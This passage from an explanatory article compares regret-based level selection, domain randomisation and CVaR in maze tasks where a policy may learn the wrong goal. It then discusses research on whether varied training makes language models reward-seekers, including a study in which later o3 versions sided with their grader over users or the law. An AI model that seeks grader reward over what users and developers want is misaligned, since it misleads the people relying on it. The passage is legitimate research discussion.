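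Regret-based training took about twice as long as randomisation for the same number of training steps, roughly 80 minutes instead of 40 in the two cheese tasks. Spending the extra time on more randomised training would not have closed the gap. In the dish task, randomisation eventually learned the right goal at a share of 0.1%, but at lower shares it still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

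The thresholds depend on details that have little to do with the levels. In the dish task, the policy's input contained six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, which made the dish easier to learn about. With only one copy of each, plain randomisation was fairly robust even when revealing levels were very rare. We therefore can't use the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun to predict how much variation another task needs.

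### A level that no policy can solve

CVaR also gives extra weight to environments where a policy does badly, so it might seem to do the same job as regret. The two differ when some environments are bad for every policy. Consider ten equally likely levels, one of which has its cheese walled in:

| Policy | Eight ordinary levels | One revealing level | One unsolvable level | CVaR, worst 10% | CVaR, worst 20% | Largest regret |
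|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Goes to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No level has a lower return than the unsolvable one. CVaR at 10% therefore puts all the weight on that level and is the same for every policy. CVaR at 20% is higher for the right policy, but half the weight is still on a level from which the agent can learn nothing. Regret in the unsolvable level is zero because the best achievable return there is also zero.

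In the corner task, about 18% of the ordinary levels were unsolvable, so CVaR over the worst tenth of them would be zero for every policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the extreme case by having the same methods store the levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret. For most proportions of revealing levels, about 80% of the stored levels were then unsolvable, and the policies did badly even on ordinary levels.

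Regret excludes losses that no policy could have avoided, so an operator who wants to know how badly a policy can perform on a difficult floor still needs to measure the returns themselves.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) reports less encouraging results for regret-based selection. In the main task, a simulated wheeled robot had to reach a goal among obstacles, using distance readings from a laser scanner. When four robots shared the space, no regret-based method beat plain domain randomisation. With one robot, all methods had similar success rates averaged over all levels.

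The levels that the methods chose explain this result. Averaged over training, the policy already succeeded in 84% to 97% of attempts at the stored levels, so much of the training went to levels it had mastered. Of the two common regret estimates, one did not correlate with how much the policy could still learn from a level, and the other correlated only weakly. Both estimates rely on the critic, and Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic was inaccurate because the robot could see so little of its surroundings. Regret-based selection may have worked better for Abdel Sadek and colleagues because their estimate uses measured returns instead of the critic's predictions and their mouse could see the whole maze.

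In the single-robot task, Rutherford and colleagues removed all unsolvable levels and then chose the remaining levels with the highest failure rate, which is close to choosing by true regret. The resulting policy was among the best in the study. The same rule performed poorly when they left the unsolvable levels in.

They propose a simpler score, p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the policy solves a level. The score is highest at p = 0.5 and zero for levels that the policy always or never solves. The method tries thousands of random levels, trains on the highest-scoring ones, and repeats this as the policy improves. To compare policies, the team drew 10,000 solvable levels, found the fraction on which each policy did worst, and ran the policy on those levels again so that bad luck in the first runs would not count against it. The success rate in the second runs is a CVaR over levels.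 By this measure, the new method beat both randomisation and the practical regret-based methods in the single-robot task and in a standard maze. In the single-robot task, it took 46 minutes per run, against 42 for randomisation. As defined, the score works only for deterministic tasks that end in success or failure.

This score may do little to prevent a policy from learning the wrong goal, though. A mouse that always goes to the corner never solves the revealing levels, so p = 0 and the score is zero, the same as for an unsolvable level. If the mouse finds the cheese by accident in a tenth of attempts, the score is 0.09 out of a maximum of 0.25, and the level might be selected. Exact regret would be high in both cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied this kind of score as a remedy for wrong goals. Rutherford and colleagues' tests measure skill at reaching a goal that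 is clear throughout training, so their results don't contradict the finding that regret can pick out rare revealing levels.

### Varied training and reward-seeking

Moving the cheese makes "go to the corner" a bad strategy, but more variety could also favour an unwanted strategy that works everywhere. The main example is language models, which developers train by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, with a grader that scores the answers. A reward-seeking model gives whatever answer it predicts the grader will score highly, whether or not the user or developer wanted it.

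*Physics of RL*, an essay with a toy model, hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Simple arithmetic shows a possible reason. Suppose there is enough computation for 10,000 episodes, split evenly among the environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn reward in about 1,000 episodes if there are ten environments, but in only about ten if there are 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere can earn reward in all 10,000 episodes in both cases.

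In the essay's model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough.

The argument applies to unwanted strategies that the training reward never penalises. It doesn't imply that variety is harmful in general, because going to the cheese also works across environments. Minimax regret would not help against such unpenalised strategies. If the grader's scores are the reward, a model that always gets the highest possible score has zero regret in every environment, even where the grader is wrong. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the reward is correct in the revealing levels.

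The hypothesis that variety favours reward-seeking appears to be untested. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. Apollo Research says it verified the framework empirically across training methods and models, but that is not a test of this hypothesis. A direct test would train copies of one model with equal computation, some on few environments and others on many, then compare how often they seek reward.

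The closest measurements concern the amount of training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Apollo Research and OpenAI took four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run without safety training, and taught each version what its grader likes and what another authority, such as users or the law, likes instead. Later versions sided with the grader more often. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried the method on the open model Olmo 3, before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways besides the variety of their training, so comparing them doesn't test the hypothesis either.
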